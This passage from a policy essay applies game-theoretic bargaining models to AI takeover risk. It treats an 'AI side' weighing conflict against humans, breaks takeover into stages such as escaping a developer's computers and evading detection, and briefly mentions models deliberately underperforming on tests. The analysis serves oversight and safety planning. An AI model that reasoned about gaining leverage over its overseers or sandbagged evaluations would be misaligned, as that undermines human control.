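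Several research groups have tried to measure how language models value the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and different amounts one to sixty months later. Hyperbolic curves fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. This suggests larger models gave considerable weight to distant rewards, although the main analysis excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

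In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people on a standard questionnaire about money. At the rates they report, people would value $100 in 180 days at about $30 today, and the models would value it at between $56 and $77.

Neither figure is a sensible value for δ. At 0.96 a year, the same $100 would be worth about $98, so both people and models appear far less patient than either side in the running example. A person's preference for quick cash is weak evidence of how a government would value its country's independence in ten years, and we can't tell from a model's answers about cash how a system with hidden goals would value control of the future.

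The models' answers were also unstable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet. It chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on the order of the options. The most capable models they tested almost always chose correctly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used smaller amounts, up to about $85, and found that most models, including some reasoning models, did not become steadily less willing to wait as delays grew or rewards shrank.

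Developers therefore have no reliable measurement of an AI system's patience, and their own patience depends on ethics as much as evidence. It is safer to assume a factor close to 1 for both. If developers plan for 0.96 but the people or systems involved are more patient, ten years of apparently safe growth would take the AI side to 0.45, when the true ceiling was close to 0.30.

### Why conflict may come only after years of peace

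Krainin's other main finding is that a power shift can cause war after a delay. Suppose everyone expects the AI side's power to stay at 0.05 for five years and then jump to 0.35 in the sixth. Discounted over six years, 0.35 is worth 0.27 today, below the threshold of 0.30, so humans have no reason to fight now. But in the fifth year the jump is one year away and worth 0.34, so no bargain can prevent a conflict.

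Both sides can see this from the start and still prefer to wait. A conflict destroys a fifth of everything that remains, so delaying it leaves five undamaged years for the two sides to share. If they waited and then fought, humans could receive up to about 19.9 in total, compared with 19 if they fought at once. The AI side would do no worse than by fighting now.

A few years without conflict are weak evidence that a plan for AI growth is safe. An assessor has to repeat the calculation for each future date in the plan, starting from the AI side's expected power on that date. These later checks can reveal conflicts that the first one missed, but they never replace the limit set at the start or raise it when the AI side reaches it.

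If the jump in the sixth year comes from a planned training run, the delay also gives developers time to divide the run into smaller steps or cancel it. They would have to do so before the fifth year, and convincingly enough that neither side prepared for a conflict, because otherwise the AI side might strike first.

Humans can also lose the opportunity to fight. In the example with twelve monthly gains, they have the strongest reason to fight at the start. After the seventh gain, the AI side's power is 0.40, and humans could secure only 0.48 of each later year's value by fighting. They could keep as much as 0.48 by waiting until the end, and would avoid conflict. If they have not fought by this point, their best choice is to accept the remaining gains. A developer might take the return of calm as a sign that the bargain had survived, when humans had become too weak to benefit from fighting.

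### How humans can keep the peace and still lose

Passing the cumulative check means that the two sides can avoid conflict, but the terms can still get worse for humans. This table shows the share of each year's value that humans could keep in the running example once the AI side's power had settled at different levels.

| AI side's power | Humans' share if the AI side takes all the savings | Humans' share if humans keep all the savings |
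|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

At a discount factor of 0.96, the AI side could move from the top row to the bottom one in just over thirty years without making conflict unavoidable. Fighting would never be clearly better for humans than accepting the next small loss, and by the end they would keep at best a fifth of the value.

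Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, describes how this can happen when the disputed object is itself a source of strength. Two states divide a territory, and each state's share this year determines its chance of winning a war next year. Each year one state proposes a new division, which the other can accept or fight over. As long as small changes in territory lead to small changes in military strength, war never breaks out. Instead, the proposing state uses "salami tactics", asking each year for the most that the other would give up rather than fight.

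In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The yearly slice is then c(1 − δ)², where δ is the yearly discount factor and c is the cost of war to the state that is giving way, measured in years of the whole territory's value. If a war would cost that state a fifth of everything at stake and δ is 0.96, c is 5 and the slice is 0.008 of the territory. A state that begins with half would have nothing left after about 60 years. If the states are more patient and δ is 0.99, the same fifth makes c 20 and the slice 0.002, so the state still loses everything, but over about 250 years.

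How strongly territory affects military strength determines whether the slicing stops. If an extra tenth of the territory adds much less than a tenth to the chance of winning, the weaker state can still defend what remains, and the two states reach a stable division. If it adds more than a tenth, the state that starts ahead can take everything or nearly everything.

Even a stable division can be very unequal if war would cause large losses. Suppose an extra tenth of the territory adds only a twentieth to the chance of winning. The proposing state then ends up with nine-tenths of the territory if war would cause losses worth a fifth of the whole, but only six-tenths if the losses would be worth a twentieth.

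Computing power and access to other computers could matter to AI systems as territory does to states, because they are useful in themselves and would also help in a conflict. No one knows whether an extra tenth of the world's computing power would add more or less than a tenth to the AI side's chance of winning, and the effect may vary. Fearon notes that war becomes possible if a small concession brings a sudden military advantage, such as control of the far side of a river. Giving an AI system access that lets it run copies of itself beyond its developer's reach might be a similar concession.

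Fearon expects that once a state is weak enough, it will "go out of business" quietly rather than fight a war it would almost certainly lose. But some very weak states have fought anyway, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939. Fearon suggests that such states may hope for outside help or want to protect their reputation, or that their leaders' interests may differ from their citizens'. Humans facing a much stronger AI side might also fight when Fearon's model predicts that they would give in.

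*Salami Tactics* (2021) identifies five conditions that make taking small gains repeatedly attractive to expanding states: retaliation would do serious damage, the other side is unlikely to reverse the gain, the gain is easy to make, the expanding state can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to take. AI systems could benefit from most of these conditions without planning to. Companies that have reorganised their work around a system would find it expensive to withdraw its access, and each new permission would look minor compared with what they had already granted. A limit on single gains, without a limit on the total, would also calm fears about the next step.

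The share humans keep is only part of what matters to them. If AI makes the economy much larger, a smaller share could be worth more than everything they have today. When AI power reaches 0.68, humans' guaranteed share is about a third of what it was at 0.05, so tripling the economy would roughly make up for the loss. This is a strong argument for allowing some growth in AI power. But the guarantee falls to zero as the AI side approaches certain victory, and no amount of economic growth can compensate for that.

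Mohseni agrees that satisfying humans takes relatively fewer resources as growth continues, but argues that this gives an AI side no reason to satisfy them if it doesn't care about them. If such an AI side had nearly all the bargaining power, it would give people only enough to keep them doing useful work for it, unless people could get more by ending the bargain.

Mohseni also considers humans who can halt the transition without a conflict and keep their current terms. They would stop as soon as the next agreement would leave them worse off, with the expected loss in their share outweighing their part of the extra output, even if further growth could have benefited both sides. They would not wait for the AI side's power to reach 0.30, because they would lose much less by stopping than by fighting. Mohseni shows that if the AI side could bind itself to a later share, humans would no longer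 stop growth that could benefit both sides.

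## Making the growth of power part of the bargain

The two sides could agree on how powerful the AI side will become. If it never becomes strong enough to demand new terms, humans don't have to rely on its promise to give them a share later.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why rising states don't always prevent wars in this way. States often negotiate over weapons, fleets and the position of troops, yet in most models of preventive war they can't affect changes in power. In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain in two successive periods. Each offer divides territory, which both states value, and military resources, which are useful only in war. The military resources a state holds at the end of the first period determine its chance of winning a war in the second. If a state rejects an offer, war begins.

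Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in this model, however large or fast the change in power would otherwise have been. A rising state that gives up resources now reduces what it could win by fighting later. Its strength then limits what it can demand, whatever it has promised.

In the two-year example, a jump in the AI side's power from 0.05 to 0.7 ruled out peace, because humans could get 1.49 by fighting at once and at most 1.42 by waiting. If the AI side could give up enough capability for its power to reach only 0.36, it could offer humans everything in the first year and keep everything saved by avoiding conflict in the second. Humans would still get about 1.49. The AI side would gain most from its own restraint in this case, getting about 0.47, roughly six times the 0.08 it could expect from a conflict now.

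The result depends heavily on the assumptions that states can divide resources as finely as they like and that their chances of winning change smoothly with the resources they hold. Under these assumptions, some division always leaves both states as strong as they are today, so a bargain that works now will work again in the next period. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power can't explain a war by itself. Something must also have made it impossible, or too difficult, to negotiate over power.

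The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of Chadefaux's main examples. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy in the world, but the United States had a stronger economy and had announced plans for a navy "second to none". Japan was also expanding its fleet. The treaty limited the navies of all three countries, as well as those of France and Italy. Although the United States could have overtaken Britain, it scrapped older battleships and others it was still building.

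The treaty is good evidence that states will trade away future power, but weaker evidence that doing so prevents war, because no one knows whether Britain would have fought. Chadefaux suspects that many similar cases leave no record, because states that expect a hostile reaction hold back without negotiating. This is plausible but hard to test.

### When power is difficult to trade

War can return if the parties can't adjust power in small enough steps. For example, a state can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon. A state that can give up only too little or too much power either fails to reassure its rival or becomes the vulnerable side itself.

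Fearon shows that even very small steps can be too large for patient states. Suppose state A has an even chance of winning a war against state B but holds only a fifth of the territory, and the smallest piece it could gain is another twentieth. War would cost each side a fifth of everything at stake, and both have a discount factor of 0.96. A would rather fight than keep its current share. B would rather fight than give up the piece if losing it would raise A's chance of winning by more than about 0.019, so above that limit the two states go to war. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is below 0.005.

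Training a new AI model can produce this kind of jump. A developer can choose a smaller training run, but it can't be sure that a small increase in computing power will produce a small increase in p. Deployment is easier to do gradually, because a developer can add copies, users and permissions a few at a time. But this only limits the power that comes from deployment. If a finished model can already escape from its developer's computers, releasing it to customers gradually won't remove that ability.

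Knowledge and experience are also difficult to give up. Chadefaux replies that they matter mostly in combination with material resources, and offers a simple formula in which power equals MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material capabilities, I is immaterial ones, and a is the weight of the material ones. A state that can't reduce I can still lower its power to any level by reducing M.

For an AI system, M might be computing power and I the skills it has learned. If the two have equal weight, developers can offset a doubling of skill by halving the system's computing power. If computing power has a weight of a quarter and skill three quarters, they have to cut computing power to an eighth. Limiting hardware therefore becomes less practical as the weight of skill grows, and it also limits the work customers pay for, which runs on the same hardware.

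This overlap between benefits and power is another of Chadefaux's exceptions. A larger economy can support a larger army, but China might still refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. Using AI systems in the economy likewise brings in revenue and gives the systems more power, so developers can't limit that power without losing some of the revenue.

If an AI system values two offers equally in return for its cooperation, humans should choose the one that adds less to its power. Computing time that the system can use freely could help it in a later conflict, while money in escrow or a promise to preserve its weights would add much less to its power.

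States have sometimes restricted the sources of military power without stopping growth altogether. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and other countries founded in 1951, put two industries essential to war under a common authority that could monitor and fine members, while still allowing Germany's economy to grow. A comparable agreement on AI would target the capabilities most useful for a takeover, but that would be harder if those capabilities were the same general skills that make a system commercially valuable.

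In Fearon's model, a state is much more careful about a concession that also affects its future strength. In the earlier example of salami tactics, a state gave up 0.008 of the territory each year. If land had no effect on its military power, it would give up a fifth of the territory at once, equal to 25 years of these concessions. Developers who recognised that access to computers gives AI systems power would likewise grant that access more slowly.

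Fearon's peaceful result also requires both states to value the future equally. Chadefaux drops this assumption and finds that war can occur. Suppose two evenly matched states bargain for two years, and each would lose 0.05 by going to war. The declining state makes the offers, and its chance of winning a war next year depends on how much territory it holds this year. That chance would be 0.2 with 55 percent of the territory and 0.3 with 65 percent.

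If both states value next year as much as this one, they can agree on 65 percent. Each gets 1.00 over the two years, compared with 0.95 from fighting. But if the rising state cares only about this year, it will let the declining state have at most 55 percent, because it could get 0.45 by fighting. The declining state would then receive 0.80 over the two years, so it would rather fight.

An AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon may be like the impatient rising state, with little reason to accept less power now for a better bargain later. Pacing partly avoids this problem, because developers don't need the system's consent to withhold capability. The developers' own impatience then matters more. A company that needs revenue this year might allow growth that a more patient government would use force to stop.

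Agreements over power are also harder to make with more than two parties. Chadefaux considers a state with a neighbour on each side. One neighbour is declining, and the concessions needed to reassure it would weaken the state against the other. Suppose that after making them, the state would face a 0.6 chance of defeat by the other neighbour. If it fought the declining neighbour instead, it would have a 0.8 chance of winning. Winning would reduce the chance of defeat by the other neighbour to 0.3, and losing would raise it to 0.9, for an average of 0.42. War is therefore the better choice if the total losses from fighting are below about 0.17 of a year's value.

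Chadefaux leaves out alliances and doesn't claim that the result applies to every three-sided conflict. But the result describes a familiar problem for AI developers, since a company that limits its own systems may lose ground to competitors that don't.

Domestic politics can also undermine such agreements. Many right-wing politicians and the army in Japan saw a follow-up to the Washington treaty as a betrayal, and in 1930 an attacker tried to assassinate Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had signed it. Even when a leader can make such an agreement, a successor who values military power for its own sake may abandon the agreement. An AI developer's board, investors or government could likewise replace the people who agreed to go slowly.

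### Giving capability in instalments

Economists have studied a related problem called hold-up, in which one party pays for an investment and the other can take the benefits without paying its share. The economic results most favourable to pacing come from models in which many small investments can support cooperation that one large investment would destroy.

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, consider an extreme case in which a seller does work for a buyer, no court can enforce payment, and the buyer can keep the work without paying. If the seller had to do all the work at once, the buyer would have no reason to pay, so the seller would do none. But the seller can divide the work into instalments and stop permanently if the buyer misses a payment. The buyer then pays for each instalment as long as paying costs less than losing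 the future work.

In the paper's numerical example, work that costs the seller k is worth 2√k to the buyer. The two parties' combined gain is largest, at 1, when the total cost of the work is 1. After each instalment, the relationship has a 10 percent chance of ending for an unrelated reason. The seller can deliver instalments of 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and so on. The total approaches 0.81, and on average the parties get 90 percent of the possible gain. The instalments have to shrink because the buyer has less future work to lose as the total approaches its limit.

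The chance of an early end has a large effect, as the table shows for the same example.

| Chance that the relationship ends after each instalment | First instalment | Total if the relationship lasts | Average share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.49 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 50% |

A developer could use the same method with an AI system, adding access or capability in stages and continuing only if the system cooperated. The system would have to value these additions, and the developer would need some way to check its behaviour. A single large addition would leave the developer with much less to withhold. Judging from the table, replacing models every few months could also be a problem, because a system that doesn't expect to receive the next addition has little reason to earn it. This matters less if the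 system cares about what its successors receive.

Cooperation becomes much more fragile when both parties know which instalment will be the last. If there are ten, the buyer has nothing to lose by refusing to pay for the tenth, so the seller won't provide it. The ninth is then effectively the last, so the same reasoning applies to it and, in turn, to each earlier instalment, and the parties conclude that they shouldn't begin.

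A fixed cost for each instalment has the same effect, because eventually the remaining gains are too small to justify it. But Pitchford and Snyder note that people in experiments often cooperate for several rounds even when they know a game will end. A little generosity can also be enough to sustain cooperation, for example if a seller is willing to hammer in the last nail for free. Developers shouldn't count on either with an AI system whose goals they don't know, especially if it reasons further ahead than people usually do.

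This conflicts with the cumulative condition. If the humans are patient, the AI side's power must stop growing by the time it reaches 0.30. But if developers announce a final increase to 0.30, the AI side will know when cooperation will stop earning it more power.

Developers could avoid a fixed last step by making each increase smaller than the one before. Suppose they allow the AI side a quarter of the remaining room each year. Its power would rise by about 0.063 in the first year and by less than 0.005 in the tenth, when it would reach about 0.286. There would always be another increase to come, but after some years, testing a system before each one would probably cost more than the extra capability was worth.

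An AI system also differs from the buyer in Pitchford and Snyder's model because each increase in its power makes conflict more attractive to it. The buyer can refuse to pay, but it doesn't become more dangerous to the seller as it receives more work. In the running example, fighting is worth 0.04 of each year's value to the AI side at the start and 0.24 when its power reaches 0.30. The AI side therefore has the most to gain from fighting when it has the least growth left to expect. By then, humans need to be offering it something else, worth at least 0.24 a year, that they can stop providing if it breaks the agreement.

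A model of foreign investment suggests how the growth of power might be made part of a bargain. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) studies a company whose investments a host country could seize. An agreement can hold because the country would lose future investment if it seized what is already there. The company invests less than the efficient amount at first and more over time, and under some conditions investment approaches the efficient level.

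In Pitchford and Snyder's model, the threat to stop work has little effect once the work is almost complete, whereas the company in Thomas and Worrall's model can keep threatening to withhold new investment. An AI system similarly needs a continuing supply of electricity and computing power, which humans can cut off as long as they control it. But they can't withhold a skill the system has already learned. Supplies that humans have to renew are therefore a better basis for a lasting bargain than permanent increases in capability.

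The terms may still get worse for the investor. Thomas and Worrall find that the investor's expected future returns fall over time. This matches an observation by R. Vernon, who called such an arrangement an obsolescing bargain. Humans could likewise keep the peace with AI systems while receiving a smaller and smaller share.

But instalments don't always have to shrink. Pitchford and Snyder contrast their result with a model of venture capital in which the investor gains collateral at each stage. This improves the investor's position, so the payments can eventually grow and the series can have a known end. If each stage of AI development gave humans better defences or more reliable ways to inspect AI systems, humans might be able to allow larger steps later.

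### How developers could bind themselves

In Chadefaux's model, the rising state gives up capability, whereas with pacing humans, the declining side, withhold it. Humans then don't have to trust the AI side to weaken itself, but the commitment is easier to reverse. A navy that scraps a battleship needs years to replace it, while a developer that cancels a training run this year can start it next year, perhaps with better methods and cheaper chips. The developer therefore has to keep its promise every time it could train a stronger model.

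Even if the limit is good for humans overall, an individual developer may want to break it. Suppose one more increase in capability would add 1 percent to the value produced each year but reduce what humans could guarantee themselves by 4 percent. Humans as a group should refuse, but a company that keeps a tenth of the extra value and bears a ten-thousandth of the loss would gain by going ahead. If other people expect this, they have reason to shut the systems down early, even if the company intends to respect the limit.

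In a 2013 model by Powell, a government chooses how fast to consolidate its power over an armed opposition. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, notes that this model is mainly about how civil conflicts end, and asks what could make a ruler stop gaining power while the opposition can still fight. Many earlier models assume that institutions such as courts or parliaments can enforce a limit, but Luo wants to explain why a ruler would obey those institutions.

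In Luo's model, a ruler divides a fixed income with an opposition that sometimes gets a chance to fight. When there is no immediate threat, the ruler sometimes gets a chance to become more powerful, up to a physical limit set by factors such as geography and military technology. If the opposition expects the ruler to do this, it demands more money to remain peaceful. The ruler may be unable to pay that much, because it can't credibly promise future payments and so can offer only the current year's income.

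A lower limit on power can nevertheless be self-enforcing if the ruler prefers peace at that limit to greater power followed by conflict. The opposition must also be willing to fight if the ruler goes further, which requires that the ruler can no longer offer it enough to keep the peace. The ruler can't commit to a lower limit if the physical limit is extremely high or extremely low. In between, several limits may be possible, but the parties may fail to settle on any of them. If each suspects the other of planning to break the agreement, both have reason to act on their suspicions, and conflict follows.

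The AI side might eventually resemble Luo's ruler if AI systems come to control their own development. For now, the main question is who would punish a developer that broke its own limit. The AI side would have little reason to object, since it would gain power from the breach. Other people would have to enforce the limit, for example through a government that could cut off the developer's computing power. Luo's second condition suggests that this threat would be weak if the government would accept something else instead, such as higher tax revenue or early access to the new model for its armed forces.

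The government would also have to notice the breach. Monteiro reports in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that in his model with Debs, a state whose investment decisions are fully visible never provokes a war, because it expects to be attacked if it invests and so decides not to.

The parties could also give the decision to someone else. Chadefaux compares agreements over power to handing monetary policy to an independent central bank, so that politicians can't lower interest rates whenever it suits them. An independent body could similarly control the computing power a developer needs for larger training runs. But Luo's question about institutions also applies here, because the body would need supporters who would resist if the developer or a government tried to overrule it.

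Luo finds that communication between the parties can prevent conflicts caused by mutual suspicion, but makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to a limit. With developers, a likely danger is renegotiation after a breach. Once a more powerful model exists, a regulator may prefer agreeing on a new limit to shutting the model down, and a developer that expects this has less reason to respect the original limit.

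The AI system also needs assurance from the developer. A developer that has promised more access in return for cooperation may be tempted to accept the cooperation and then refuse the access, and an AI system that expects this has no reason to cooperate. The developer therefore has to convince other people that it won't exceed the schedule, and convince the AI system that it won't fall short of the schedule while the system keeps its side of the bargain. A ban on larger models would address only the first concern. A fixed schedule of increases would address the second, but it could force the developer to continue even after discovering that a planned step was more dangerous than expected.

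## Translating capability into a chance of successful takeover

A developer can write a schedule using things it can measure, such as the computing power it uses for training or a model's score on a test. But the single-step and cumulative conditions concern p, and, as Goldstein concedes, there is no obvious way to convert a test score into p. p probably doesn't rise in a straight line with capability, so equal gains in capability can use up different amounts of the room below the ceiling of 0.30.

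### Why equal gains in capability can have unequal effects

An AI system attempting a takeover would have to succeed at several stages. It might have to break out of its developer's computers, avoid detection, obtain its own hardware and stop humans from shutting it down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models cyberattacks as a similar chain of stages and multiplies together the chances of success at each one, given that the earlier stages have succeeded.

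If a takeover has four stages and the AI side has a 47 percent chance at each, its chance of completing all four, p, is about 0.05. Raising the chance at each stage to 66 percent increases p to 0.19. Raising it by the same amount again, to 85 percent, increases p to 0.52, so the second improvement adds more than twice as much to p as the first.

One weak stage can make the effects of capability gains even more uneven. If a system has a 95 percent chance of success at each of three stages but only a 6 percent chance at the fourth, p is again about 0.05. Raising the first three to 100 percent increases p only to 0.06, while raising the fourth to 60 percent increases it to above 0.5. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that a capability may be of little concern by itself but dangerous in combination with another.

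Alternative routes have the opposite effect. In Anterola and colleagues' model, an attacker can get into a network either by tricking someone into giving access or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method independently works 40 percent of the time, at least one works 64 percent of the time. Improving one of them to 60 percent raises the total only to 76 percent, because the attacker would often have got in by the other method anyway.

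Defences can also work fully against systems below some level of capability and fail against those above it. If a developer needs an hour to notice and stop a system that is copying itself elsewhere, the system will succeed only if it can finish in less than an hour. Most of the progress towards that speed gives the system no usable power, just as half a nuclear weapon gives none in Chadefaux's example.

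A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, may register little of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how quickly the score rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the chance of a takeover followed a similar curve but a takeover was much harder than the benchmark, two equal gains in capability could raise the score from 82 to 95 to 99 percent while p rose from 0.05 to 0.19 to 0.51. A developer watching the score would think that progress was slowing down.

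### Two ways to model a contest

Economists use contest functions to calculate each side's chance of winning from the effort or resources it commits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families of them. In the ratio form,

p = Aᵐ/(Aᵐ + Hᵐ),

where A is the AI side's resources, H is the humans' resources, and m determines how much an advantage in resources counts. When p is 0.05, the odds are 1 to 19. Doubling the AI side's resources multiplies the odds by 2ᵐ. If m is 1, p rises to about 0.10, and a second doubling takes it to 0.17. If m is 3, the first doubling takes p to just under 0.30, barely inside both the single-step limit and the ceiling, and the second takes it to 0.77.

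In the logistic form, what counts is the difference between the two sides:

p = 1/(1 + exp[k(H − A)]),

where k determines how steep the curve is. The running example is simplest in units that make k equal to 1. The AI side starts 2.94 units behind, which gives it a 0.05 chance. Each gain of 1.5 multiplies its odds by about 4.5, so two such gains take the odds from 1 to 19 to about 4.5 to 19 and then 20 to 19. In terms of p, that is 0.05, 0.19 and 0.51.

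The first gain in capability adds 0.14 to p, well below the single-step limit of 0.26. The second gain is the same size but adds 0.32, which exceeds the limit of 0.27 from the new starting point, so no bargain can hold through it.

If the developer halves the second gain to 0.75, p rises by only 0.14, to 0.33, which meets the single-step condition. But the series as a whole still exceeds the ceiling of 0.30, even after discounting. If each step takes a year, 0.33 in two years is worth about 0.31 today. For patient humans, gains from the starting point can total at most 2.1 units. The first gain uses 1.5 of these, leaving 0.6 for all later models combined.

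Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio form suits battles on an open field with full information, while the logistic form suits conflicts in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A conflict with AI systems would probably be closer to the second kind, since neither side would know much about the other's abilities and both could have places to hide. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions* notes that the two forms are equivalent after a logarithmic transformation, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. If a capability index tracks the logarithm of an AI side's useful resources, the ratio form also produces the S-shaped curve.

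Steepness matters much more. Jia and colleagues describe a derivation in which each side's performance depends on its effort and luck, and the side that performs better wins. Less luck makes the curve steeper. With no luck, the stronger side always wins, as in Frederick Lanchester's equations for military combat, and p jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where the two sides are equal. In the running example, the first gain alone would raise p from 0.05 to 0.51 if k were doubled, but only to 0.10 if k were halved.

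The early part of the curve shows little about which case applies. A gain of 0.1 at the start adds about 0.005 to p when k is 1 and about 0.010 when k is 2. No test of takeover ability could tell these apart, although one plan for later growth would be far more dangerous than the other.

### Whether recent progress has been smooth

A large power shift can come from an unusually large gain in capability, or from an ordinary gain where the curve relating capability to the chance of takeover is steep. There is much better evidence about the size of capability gains than about the steepness of the curve. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.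 For models without this feature, the rate was 6 points a year.

Growth at the new rate has been fairly steady. Between September 2024 and June 2026, reasoning models raised the record twelve times. OpenAI's o1 raised it by 6 points, and none of the other increases was much above 3. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also found a faster trend rather than a single jump, with growth accelerating in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

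In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. Epoch's trend put the expected record for that week at 168, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1. The model was about five months ahead of the trend but still just inside the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but note that it is only one data point.

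No one has measured how capability points convert into p, the chance of a successful takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's progress of 14 points is worth 1.5 units on the logistic scale. Five points would then raise p from 0.05 to 0.08, or from 0.30 to 0.42. Because the same gain adds more to p at the higher starting point, a developer could keep every model exactly on the trend and still have to worry about the later ones.

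An overall index can also hide a jump in one area. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent range of three to thirteen months. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Some benchmarks first used to compare Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked similar until harder tests appeared.

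The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

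An attacker must be able to both find flaws and exploit them. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, a jump in exploitation could greatly increase the chance of a successful attack. This fits a result from a simulated network called Cooling Tower, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, and earlier models may have been getting further without finishing, but we would expect this pattern from a task with many necessary stages when only full completion counts as success.

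The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar distinction in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thinks the model's general capability was in line with past progress, given its larger size and the time that had passed, although being able to increase size again was itself close to a break in the trend. But he also thinks its cyber abilities had crossed a threshold and become frightening. Smooth progress on an index is therefore weak evidence that p is changing smoothly.

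### What the scores leave out

Even an accurate measure of hacking ability covers only part of what a takeover requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the tests could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. They also couldn't show whether it could keep control of a network after the owners noticed, or turn that control into lasting power over people.

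High scores don't guarantee competence at ordinary work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of the index. This suggests that a takeover requiring months of reliable work would be harder than the scores imply, but it is less reassuring about one requiring only a few hours of very good hacking.

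The scores also measure only the AI side, not human defences. In the logistic form, a gain of 1.5 for the AI side raises p from 0.05 to 0.19 if human defences stay the same, but only to about 0.13 if they improve by 0.5 over the same period. Organisations that used Mythos Preview to repair their software may have gained some protection from systems like it. An assessor who tracked only the AI side's score would miss this improvement, and would also miss a decline in defences, for example if a company dismissed the people who could run its systems without AI. Some models may also deliberately do badly on tests, which would make their scores too low.

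Company safety policies reflect the same gap between ability and effect. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A limit on p also concerns effect, but most available tests measure ability.

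### Estimating the curve

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, propose a way to convert test scores into probabilities. They divide a scenario into measurable steps and estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how likely each step would be to succeed with help from a model that reached a given score. The experts give ranges instead of single numbers, and a simulation combines these into a range for the final result. The method should in principle cover loss of control, but Murray and colleagues have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

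Small errors at each stage would compound quickly in an estimate of takeover. If the true chance at each of the four stages could be ten percentage points above or below 47 percent, p could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.11. Good judges are also hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, notes a shortage of experts who understand both AI development and the area at risk. Some researchers use language models as additional judges. The models' estimates can be consistent and plausible, but this doesn't show that they are accurate.

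Anterola and colleagues found it difficult to apply a similar method outside cybersecurity. They produced numbers for cyber risk, though they describe their parameter values as illustrative. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical threshold. For AI systems that automate AI research, they did not model harm and instead proposed watching for unusual increases in the rate of progress. Takeover is at least as difficult to model, because it could involve all three and has never happened.

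*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) comes closer to the right kind of curve by modeling how often weaker AI systems can successfully supervise stronger ones. But at the same capability gap, the success rate ranged from 9 to 52 percent across four games, so a curve fitted to one kind of contest might be badly wrong for another.

Published estimates of overall catastrophe are more common, but they measure something different. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of doom into the chance that transformative AI arrives, the chance that it takes over, and the chances that it is misaligned or resists correction. Only the chance of takeover resembles p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it also depends on whether a system would try. A 10 percent chance of takeover could mean a certain attempt with a 0.1 chance of success, or a 0.2 chance of an attempt with a 0.5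 chance of success. The single-step limit could permit a further gain of 0.26 in either case, but p would already be above the ceiling of 0.30 in the second.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the government limits the risk each company may take, and outside assessors estimate that risk, the chance falls to about 40 percent. The paper also considers a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. These figures are judgements that compare policies, not levels of capability. They are a reason to take pacing seriously, but a developer can't use them to work out how much p would rise with the next model.

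### A sharp threshold or a gradual rise

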